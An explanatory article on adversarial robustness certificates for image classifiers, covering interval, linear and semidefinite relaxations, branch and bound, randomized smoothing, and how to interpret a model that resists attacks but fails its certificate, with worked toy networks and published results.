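# Pessimistic robustness certificates: what a failed certificate means, and what training against a loose one costs

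## What is a robustness certificate, and why does it err towards pessimism?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no small change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can alter a machine-learning model's prediction. Researchers compute them mostly for image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most certificates that are quick to compute are conservative, meaning they fail on many inputs where the prediction is safe. When a model withstands every known attack but fails its certificate, the proof method may be too weak, or the model may have an undiscovered vulnerability. Conservatism also matters during training, because a model trained to pass a loose certificate may lose accuracy to make the proof easier, without becoming any safer.

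Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated one on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using an ImageNet picture. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. That change corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file and is too small for a viewer to notice, yet GoogLeNet put the altered picture in a different class. The same method gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits legible to a person.

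### The worst-case margin

The *perturbation ball* around an image x is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. In an 8-bit image, ε = 2/255 lets every pixel value move by up to two brightness levels. The largest change in any pixel value is the most common measure of distance, but others exist.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The *margin* m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the prediction is right when the margin is positive. The *worst-case margin* is the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation ball:

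m*(x) = min { m(x′) : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

If m*(x) is positive, no allowed change can flip the prediction, and the input is robust.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this minimum is easy to find. The margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the most damaging change moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The worst-case margin is thus exactly m(x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) develops its method from this formula. Changes too small to see can lower the margin a lot, because the sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays the same. With 150,000 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the margin can fall by 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this effect was also the main cause of adversarial examples in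 deep networks.

Deep networks are not linear, so the easy calculation doesn't work for them. Many consist of ReLU units, neurons that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Each unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the calculation becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But some units, called *unstable neurons*, are on for some inputs in the perturbation ball and off for others. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that, in the worst case, a network with n ReLU units gives 2ⁿ separate problems to solve. The paper's test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 units each, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Its solver still proved several properties of these networks, because it could disregard many of the units.

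Probably no method can verify every ReLU network both exactly and quickly. Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer. NP-hardness means that a method which solved every instance quickly could be used to solve every problem in the large class NP quickly, and nobody has such a method. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger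 than P ≠ NP, the hardness does not depend on exact weight values, because it remains when a little random noise is added to every weight. His theorem concerns networks that an adversary has chosen, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Froese and colleagues also derived more precise limits on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the logic problem 3-SAT must take to solve. OpenAI refuted the conjecture in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, so those limits are no longer supported. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the conjecture. The new algorithm does not offer a practical short cut either, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

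### A bound from each side

Since the exact worst-case margin is out of reach for most networks of practical size, researchers bracket it. An attack searches the perturbation ball for a damaging input and evaluates the network there. The margin at any one point is at least as large as the smallest margin in the ball, so the attack supplies an upper bound. A certificate usually comes from a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. A minimum over a larger set of possibilities can only be lower or equal, so the relaxation supplies a lower bound. Together they give the inequality on which the whole subject rests:

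certificate bound ≤ true worst-case margin ≤ margin found by an attack

Raghunathan and colleagues write the same chain with the signs reversed, because they measure the lead of the wrong class over the right one.

A negative number on the right proves that the input is vulnerable, and a positive number on the left proves that it is robust. A positive number on the right or a negative number on the left proves neither. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, notes that a failed attack at a given ε does not guarantee that the model is safe at that ε. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, note that a failed certificate may mean either that the input is not robust or that the verification method is too loose.

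An input is *broken* if an attack has found a point in its perturbation ball that the model misclassifies. This includes any input the model gets wrong unaltered, since the ball contains the original. An input is *certified* if the lower bound is positive. All other inputs are *undecided*. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the share of correctly classified inputs with neither a certificate nor a successful attack the "certification gap".

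Suppose an image has a margin of 3.0, the strongest available attack reduces it to 0.8, and the certificate's bound is −1.5. The worst-case margin lies somewhere between −1.5 and 0.8, so its sign is unknown. The certificate's *slack* is the true worst-case margin minus the bound. The same measurements are consistent with a worst-case margin of 0.8, where the slack is 2.3 and the image is robust, and with one of −0.2, where the slack is 1.3 and the attack has missed a real vulnerability.

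### Attacks and verifiers

The standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), starts at a random point in the perturbation ball and takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's loss, the measure of error used in training. It then moves any pixel value that has left the ball back to the boundary, and repeats. The search is heuristic, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) warn in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that such attacks can miss adversarial examples.

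*Interval bound propagation* (IBP), the common method that needs the least computation, carries a separate range for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) illustrate it in *CTBENCH* with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. Therefore y also lies between 0 and 2, so it can never be negative. *Linear relaxations* enclose each ReLU between straight lines and usually give tighter bounds, but they need more computation. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, computation grows with the square of the layer width for IBP and with the cube for the common linear methods. *Semidefinite relaxations* replace the hard problem with an optimisation over matrices, for which efficient solvers exist. Raghunathan and colleagues used one to certify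 that no attack with ε = 0.1 could push the error of their small MNIST network above 35%, compared with 4.2% on unaltered digits.

*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases, such as a certain unstable neuron being on or off, and uses relaxations to compute a quick bound for each. It splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive, and stops when every case is settled or time runs out. *Randomized smoothing* belongs to a separate family, and its certificates are only probabilistic, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) points out.

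*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. For robustness, this means that a sound verifier never declares a vulnerable input robust, and a complete verifier decides every input, given enough time. IBP and the other relaxations are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, but in practice even a complete verifier leaves some inputs undecided because time is limited. At the annual competition for these tools, every problem has a time limit, and "timeout" and "unknown" are ordinary results (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

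Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that returns "not proved" for every input is sound but useless. A certificate that fails on nearly every input is almost as useless, and is called *vacuous*.

### From single inputs to accuracy

Three percentages carry these ideas over to a whole test set:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- *Attack accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried.
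- *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust.

Every certified input is robust, and every robust input survives every attack. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the gap between them is the share of undecided inputs.

The width of that bracket depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Adversarial training* fits the model to the worst inputs that an attack such as PGD can find, so it underestimates the worst-case loss. *Certified training* takes its loss wholly or partly from a certificate's bound, which overestimates the worst case. Mao and colleagues trained networks of the same design in both ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The figures below are for ε = 2/255. MTL-IBP is a form of certified training that mixes an IBP loss with a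 PGD loss.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP (certified) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP (certified) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The true robust accuracy of the IBP network is known to within 0.11 percentage points. For the adversarially trained network, it could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The zero in that row is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds each.

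### Why designers accept the pessimism

Conservative proofs are useful because a robustness claim based on known attacks can fail when someone invents a stronger one. Raghunathan and colleagues give two examples, defensive distillation and adversarial training against a one-step attack, which withstood the attacks of their day but failed against stronger ones. A sound lower bound covers every attack within the perturbation ball, including those nobody has thought of yet.

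That guarantee holds only if every approximation in the proof errs in the same direction, towards a lower margin. An estimate of the worst-case margin that was closer to the truth on average but sometimes too high would be much less useful, because a positive value would no longer imply that the input is robust. An unjustified failure leads to further work or leaves a safe model unused, but people who trust an unjustified pass are relying on a protection that does not exist.

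Kaulen and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2025 a correct answer earned 10 points, an "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing raised a tool's score on average only if the guesses were right more than fifteen times in sixteen. When two tools disagreed, the organisers required the one that reported a violation to produce an input that violated the property, which anyone can check by running the network on it once.

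Soundness does not limit how far a bound may fall below the true value. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius, the largest ε at which an input is still robust. They also report that complete verifiers can prove high robustness for small models with strong empirical defences such as adversarial training, while most incomplete verifiers cannot.

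## Where does the slack in a certificate come from?

Slack appears when a bounding method discards information about how a network's neurons depend on one another. All neurons respond to the same image, so only some combinations of their outputs can occur. A relaxation also admits combinations that no image produces, and some of these can have a lower margin than any real image in the perturbation ball.

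### A margin with two neurons

An example with one input, s, and two ReLU units is enough to show this. Let the margin be

g(s) = 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), for s between −1 and 1.

The original input is s = 0, and its perturbation ball is the interval from −1 to 1. Below s = −0.5, both units are off and the margin is 0.3. Between −0.5 and 0, only the first unit is on, and the margin rises to 0.8. Above 0, both units are on and their slopes cancel, so the margin stays at 0.8. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.3, so the input is robust.

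IBP computes a range for each unit separately:

1. s + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.5.
2. s lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The margin is lowest when the first output is as small as possible and the second as large as possible, which gives 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7.

The certificate fails, with a slack of 1.0. The first unit outputs 0 only when s is at most −0.5, and the second outputs 1 only when s = 1. No value of s produces both outputs, but IBP does not track that the two ranges came from the same s.

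The *triangle relaxation* keeps s as a shared variable. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU over that range is a bent line. The relaxation encloses it in a triangle: the output is at least 0, at least the input, and at most the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. Call the two outputs p and q. Minimising the margin pushes p down and q up, so only these constraints matter:

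p ≥ 0, p ≥ s + 0.5, q ≤ (s + 1)/2

When s is below −0.5, p can be 0, and the lowest margin is 0.3 − (s + 1)/2, which falls as s rises. When s is above −0.5, p must be at least s + 0.5, and the lowest margin is 0.3 + s/2, which rises with s. The minimum, at s = −0.5, is 0.3 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.05. Because this is positive, the triangle relaxation certifies the input that IBP could not. A slack of 0.25 remains because the second unit actually outputs 0 at s = −0.5, while its triangle allows an output of 0.25.

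In a larger network, finding this minimum requires solving a linear program. Faster methods replace the triangle's two lower edges with a single line, and the bound depends on which line they use. One common choice, which Tang calls the parallelogram relaxation, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper edge. For the first unit that slope is 0.75, and the bound on g becomes −0.075, so the certificate fails again. A lower line with slope 0.5 brings the bound back to 0.05.

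### Depth and unstable neurons

IBP describes each range by a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. Because the radius is computed with |W|, terms of opposite sign can't cancel. If one layer makes two copies of a value s with radius 1 and the next subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP adds the radii and returns the range −2 to 2. IBP can therefore have slack even when no neuron is unstable.

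In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this effect using tightness, the width of the true output range divided by the width of IBP's range. For two linear layers with random weights, they proved that tightness falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of hidden units. With 500 hidden units it is about 0.056, so IBP's range is about 18 times as wide as the true range. The loss compounds from layer to layer, so tightness falls exponentially with depth. Untrained ReLU networks showed the same trends. Tightness also depends strongly on the training method. At ε = 2/255, a small CIFAR-10 network had a tightness of 0.001 after PGD training and 0.803 after IBP training.

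*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the IBP loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network CNN-7 had almost a hundred times the loss of the shallower CNN-5, and a much deeper residual network had a loss several orders of magnitude above both.

Linear relaxations lose precision only at unstable neurons, because they treat linear layers exactly and a ReLU that is always on or always off is itself linear. For an input range from l to u, the gap between the top of the triangle and the true ReLU is largest at input 0, where it is −lu/(u − l). That gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 1 for a range from −2 to 2. In a deep network, the ranges come from relaxing the earlier layers, so a loose early bound makes later triangles taller, which loosens the next set of ranges. A loose bound can also make a neuron look unstable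 when it is always on or always off.

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives some evidence on the number of unstable neurons. It compares two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, which PGD broke about equally often. On a typical digit, 20% of the neurons were unstable in the first network and 75% in the second. A linear certificate failed on 22% of test digits for the first network and 97% for the second. The difference is in the direction the triangle predicts, but the networks were also trained differently, so this is not a controlled comparison.

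Adding layers can shrink the absolute error as well as increase it. Tang analysed networks with d units in every layer and every weight equal to 1/dᵖ. Each further layer multiplies the error made in the first by d¹⁻ᵖ, so the error grows without bound as depth increases when p is below 1 and shrinks towards zero when p is above 1. The network's outputs scale by the same factor, so the smaller error here does not make the certificate any tighter relative to the margin. Tang also proved that, for some networks, a linear bound carried back through every layer is arbitrarily looser than one that starts from IBP ranges partway through.

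### How the semidefinite relaxation links neurons

The semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU. An output z equals ReLU(x) precisely when z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, which makes the problem hard. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore put every product of two quantities in the network, such as x², xz and z², into one large matrix and treat each entry as a separate variable. The quadratic condition is then linear in those variables.

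In a real network, the matrix entry for xz must equal x times z. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which every true table of products satisfies. Geometrically, it replaces each number with a vector and each product with the dot product of two vectors. A real network corresponds to the case where all the vectors lie along one line.

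A small example from the same paper shows what this adds. Take two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two units, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε. Either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ can reach 2ε, so the triangles allow each unit an output of 1.5ε at x₁ = ε and x₂ = 0, for a total of 3ε. But the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ always add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4ε², so the two cannot both be close to 2ε. The semidefinite relaxation tracks the squares and enforces this limit, which gives a bound of (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

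The extra computation does not always tighten the bound. For g, the semidefinite and triangle relaxations both give 0.05. The semidefinite constraints link p and q only through their shared dependence on s, which the triangle relaxation already preserves.

In large random networks the difference can be dramatic. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a network with d inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of m units, and weights chosen at random from −1 and +1. The output is the sum of the hidden units, and the task is to bound it from above. Each unit's input could in principle lie anywhere between −d and d, so its triangle allows an output of d/2 even when every network input is 0. The linear bound is therefore always at least md/2, although the true output at that point is 0. With probability at least 1 − e^−(d+m), the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times

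m√d + d√m

When m = d, the linear bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound no faster than d^1.5.

A rough calculation suggests that the semidefinite bound is too high by at most a constant factor. An input of random signs produces an output of about 0.4m√d. Giving each input the same sign as the sum of its outgoing weights produces at least about 0.8d√m. The true maximum is at least as large as either. The linear bound, by contrast, gets steadily worse as both m and d grow.

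This precision takes a lot of computation. On a four-core processor, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5. The solvers then available could not handle the large programs that convolutional networks produce.

### When is the semidefinite relaxation exact?

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proves that the relaxation can be exact for a network with one hidden layer, but only for a modified attack problem. Zhang looked for the smallest change that brings the hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target, whereas the usual problem is to find the smallest change that makes another class win.

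The relaxation of this problem is exact if the unaltered input already meets the target, in which case the answer is zero, or if ρ is small enough and the target is close enough to what the input produces. Otherwise it can be loose. For a single neuron with an original input of −1 and a target output of 1, it is loose when ρ is at least 0.5 and less than 1. The usual attack problem is the limit in which ρ grows without bound and the target moves away with it. Zhang found that the relaxation is often loose in practice in that limit. Tang cites the one-layer result without these conditions, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

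With more than one layer, the relaxation is usually loose even for the modified problem. Zhang explains this with a second ReLU placed directly after the first. The second ReLU doesn't change the function, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but it changes the shape of the relaxed problem, so the true solution is no longer guaranteed to be its optimum. In tests on a convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation was exact in up to 100% of cases when Zhang used only the first layer, and in none with two or more.

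### The convex relaxation barrier

Most fast verifiers use linear relaxations that treat neurons one at a time. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much such methods could improve. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a single ReLU, so no method in this family can beat a linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron and the tightest ranges the family can supply. The researchers also proved that methods using the dual problem, a standard way of obtaining bounds in optimisation, have the same limit.

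They then computed that limit directly. Working layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every neuron in a network, one for each end of its range, and then solved the programs for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. They also ran three methods for comparison: a fast approximate linear method, PGD, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit.

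One experiment estimated the largest ε at which an input is robust, for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that the optimal linear relaxation could certify. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. The optimal relaxation certified an ε only slightly larger than the fast method did.

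Part of a gap to PGD could be due to attacks that PGD missed. Another experiment avoids that ambiguity by using the exact solver. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, at ε = 0.1, the fast method certified 28.66% of test digits, the optimal relaxation certified 38.41%, and the exact solver proved 65.63% robust. So at least 27% of the digits were robust, but slack kept even the best possible one-neuron-at-a-time certificate from proving it.

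### Joint constraints and case splitting

Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints on groups of neurons, as *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains. For g, the single constraint p ≥ q is enough. It holds because ReLU(s + 0.5) is never smaller than ReLU(s), and adding it to the triangles raises the bound from 0.05 to exactly 0.3. A method that describes each neuron separately cannot express this constraint.

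Relaxing several neurons jointly removes the slack for some networks but not for all. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) give the example of max(x₁, x₂), written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for inputs between 0 and 1. Its largest value is 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and a suitable joint relaxation gives exactly 1. But they also prove that any relaxation that handles one layer at a time has arbitrarily large slack on some networks, even if it considers all the neurons in each layer together.

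Their counterexample works because a convex relaxation has to fill in any dents in a set. The first part of the network maps a square of inputs to a set with a dent, and the relaxation adds the missing points. At one of these points, (1, 1), the rest of the network outputs 0, although the network's true minimum over the square is 1. Relaxations that span several layers at once also fail on suitably padded networks, unless they cover the whole network. These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but they don't measure how much slack joint relaxations leave on ordinary trained networks.

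Branch and bound can remove all the slack in g with a single split, at s = 0. When s is at least 0, both units are on and the margin is exactly 0.8. When s is at most 0, the second unit is off and the first outputs at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.3. The lower of the two bounds is 0.3, the true worst case. Larger networks can need far more cases.

Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, splitting with the strongest layer-by-layer joint relaxation needs no more cases than splitting with a single-neuron one, and for some networks exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound, so the total time may not fall. The exact solver that Salman and colleagues used also splits the problem into cases, which is how it got past the barrier on the adversarially trained network. On a normally trained network of the same design,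 it left about 41% of the digits undecided at ε = 0.05.

### Lipschitz bounds

Some certificates use a Lipschitz constant L instead of following ranges through the network. Moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most Lε, so the certificate is m(x) − Lε. The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, so a common method bounds it by multiplying together the largest amplification each layer can produce.

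For g, the first layer passes any change in s to both units at full size, and the last layer can add the two changes together, so the product of the layers' factors is L = 2. Since g(0) = 0.8 and the interval extends 1 in each direction, the bound is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is worse than IBP's. The steepest slope of g is actually 1, because although both units can respond to a change in s, their effects on the margin have opposite signs and never add up to double the change.

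Even that exact constant gives only 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The certificate is calculated as if the margin kept falling at its steepest rate all the way to the edge of the ball, but g falls only between s = 0 and s = −0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the same weakness in their earlier certificate, which bounds the gradient over the entire input space and so is loose for networks whose gradient is small only near realistic images. Zhang notes that methods based on Lipschitz constants or propagated bounds are still much faster in practice than linear or semidefinite programs.

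### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common prediction. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, give the standard formula for the distance within which this prediction cannot change:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common class, p₂ is an upper confidence bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance is straight-line distance, not the largest change in any pixel value.

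The formula uses only these two probabilities from the network, so it must hold for the least robust classifier that could have produced them, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. A network whose boundary has a different shape may be far more robust than the formula guarantees.

Using a finite number of samples adds more slack. The margin g is positive for every real value of s, so its true robust radius is infinite and every noisy copy gets the right class. But a finite number of samples cannot prove that the probability of the right class is exactly 1. At 99.5% confidence, the certified radius is about 2.6σ with 1,000 samples and about 3.9σ with 100,000, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by only about half. Covering the interval from −1 to 1 with 100,000 samples therefore requires a σ of at least about 0.26.

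## What does it mean when a model resists attack but fails its certificate?

Plotting the margin of a network as small as g shows how much of its failed certificate comes from slack in the bound. Networks of practical size are too large to plot this way, so a negative bound leaves open whether the model is safe or vulnerable.

### Three networks with the same bound

The example network g has a margin of 0.8 at the original input, an IBP bound of −0.7 and a true worst-case margin of 0.3. Reversing the sign inside its second unit produces a twin:

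h(s) = 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(−s), for s between −1 and 1.

At s = 0, the margin of h is also 0.8. Its units have the same output ranges as those of g, 0 to 1.5 and 0 to 1, so IBP gives the same bound of −0.7. The bound is exact for h, because at s = −1 the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, which makes the margin −0.7. The certificate has a slack of 1.0 for g and none for h, but we can't distinguish the two networks from the bound alone.

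A simple attack would expose h. Its margin rises with s everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope downhill reaches s = −1 from any starting point. The hard cases are vulnerable networks on which the attack fails as well. A network with a single unit is enough to produce one:

f(s) = 0.8 − 15 × ReLU(s − 0.9), for s between −1 and 1.

The margin of f stays at 0.8 until s = 0.9 and then drops steeply, to −0.7 at s = 1. The unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so the IBP bound is again −0.7. The gradient is zero on the flat part, so PGD doesn't move there. It finds the drop only if it starts above 0.9. One random start in twenty does, so ten random starts all miss the vulnerability about 60% of the time.

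| Network | Margin at s = 0 | IBP bound | What PGD finds | True worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 from half of all starts, otherwise 0.8 | 0.3 |
| h | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 from every start | −0.7 |
| f | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 from 5% of starts, otherwise 0.8 | −0.7 |

When PGD misses the drop, f looks safer than g, because the lowest margin it finds is 0.8 for f and usually 0.3 for g. With a single input variable, a fine grid of test points would reveal the difference. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and testing every combination of just their highest and lowest allowed settings would take 2³⁰⁷² evaluations.

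Training can produce functions shaped like f. Raghunathan and colleagues describe defences that make the gradient small at each training image. The resulting networks tend to curve sharply close to those images, so the gradient at the image is a poor guide to how the network behaves in the rest of the perturbation ball.

### An experiment on handwritten digits

Raghunathan and colleagues ran into the ambiguity in 2018, when they tested their semidefinite relaxation on a four-layer MNIST network. The network had gone through adversarial training with PGD at ε = 0.3. They tested it on 1,000 random digits at the smaller ε of 0.1, with one attack and two certificates:

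- PGD caused an error of 9%.
- The semidefinite certificate failed on 18% of the digits, so the true error was at most 18%.
- The linear certificate failed on 100%, so it set no limit on the error at all.

Out of every 100 digits, the attack broke 9, the semidefinite method certified 82, and 9 were undecided. With only the linear certificate, 91 would have been undecided.

To learn more about the undecided digits, the researchers looked at the margin left after the PGD attack. It averaged 1.2 on digits without a semidefinite certificate and 4.5 on digits with one. Many of the uncertified digits had very small margins, and the researchers suspected that stronger attacks might break some of them.

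That suspicion is reasonable, but slack in the certificate would also make digits with small margins fail. Suppose PGD had found the exact worst case for every digit, and the certificate always understated the margin by 2. A digit with a worst-case margin of 1.2 would then fail, and one with 4.5 would pass. Small margins therefore show which digits to try first with a stronger attack, but not how many of them are vulnerable.

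Inputs that survive an attack but fail a certificate can include both robust and vulnerable ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied an exact verifier to several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. For every classifier, it raised PGD's lower bound on adversarial error and reduced the upper bound from earlier certificates. Some inputs that survived PGD were therefore vulnerable, and some that had failed a certificate were robust.

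### What a failure is worth as evidence

How worrying a failed certificate is depends on two proportions. Let q be the share of attack survivors that are in fact vulnerable, and r the share of robust inputs on which the certificate fails. A sound certificate fails on every vulnerable input. Among the survivors, the uncertified inputs therefore consist of all the vulnerable ones, a share of q, and some of the robust ones, a share of (1 − q)r. The chance that an uncertified survivor is vulnerable is

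q / (q + (1 − q)r)

Suppose q is 2% for the MNIST network. The linear certificate fails on every input, so r is 100% and the formula gives 2%, the same as q. The failure is no evidence because the certificate would have failed in any case.

The semidefinite certificate is much more informative. Of 100 digits, 91 survive PGD, and about 1.8 of those (2%) are vulnerable. None can be among the 82 certified digits, so all are among the 9 undecided ones. An undecided digit therefore has about a 20% chance of being vulnerable (1.8 out of 9). In the formula, r is about 8%.

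The assumed 2% is only an illustration, and the answer changes in proportion to it:

| Assumed share of survivors that are vulnerable (q) | Chance of vulnerability after a linear failure | Chance of vulnerability after a semidefinite failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 9.9% | 9.9% | 100% |

The last row shows the highest value of q that the experiment allows, where all 9 undecided digits are vulnerable. Whatever the true value of q, a digit that fails the semidefinite certificate is about ten times as likely to be vulnerable as it was before the test.

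A tight certificate's failures therefore deserve more attention than a loose one's. Failures of a vacuous certificate, the loosest kind, carry no information. An exact verifier that has run to completion never fails on a robust input, so r is zero and a failure proves that the input is vulnerable.

### False reassurance

Someone who dismisses a failed certificate as slack assumes that q is small. The attack that the inputs survived can't confirm this, because q measures what that attack missed. A stronger attack can put a lower bound on q, and for many published defences that bound turned out to be very high.

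Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the slope an attack needs to follow was missing, random or otherwise useless. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a brighter pixel. The row changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.031, this attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network that used the encoding from 80% to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding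 kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. For defences that rely on random changes to the input or the network, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

After that, most designers began to test their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are built for one particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they took from major conferences, almost all of which had undergone some adaptive testing.

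One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the margin changes abruptly and its slope at any one point is nearly meaningless. In the original tests, which used attacks of 20 to 40 steps, the adversarially trained version had 50.0% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random changes to the image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% in 100 steps.

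A more recent case shows how gradually such a result can unravel. The defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack, a widely used standard suite of attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, repeated that test on CIFAR-10 and measured 61.8% accuracy. They then made the attack stronger in stages:

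1. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%.
2. Attacking a version with a simpler way of combining predictions, then transferring the altered images to the real defence, reduced it to 32.6%.
3. Averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness reduced it to 27.5%.
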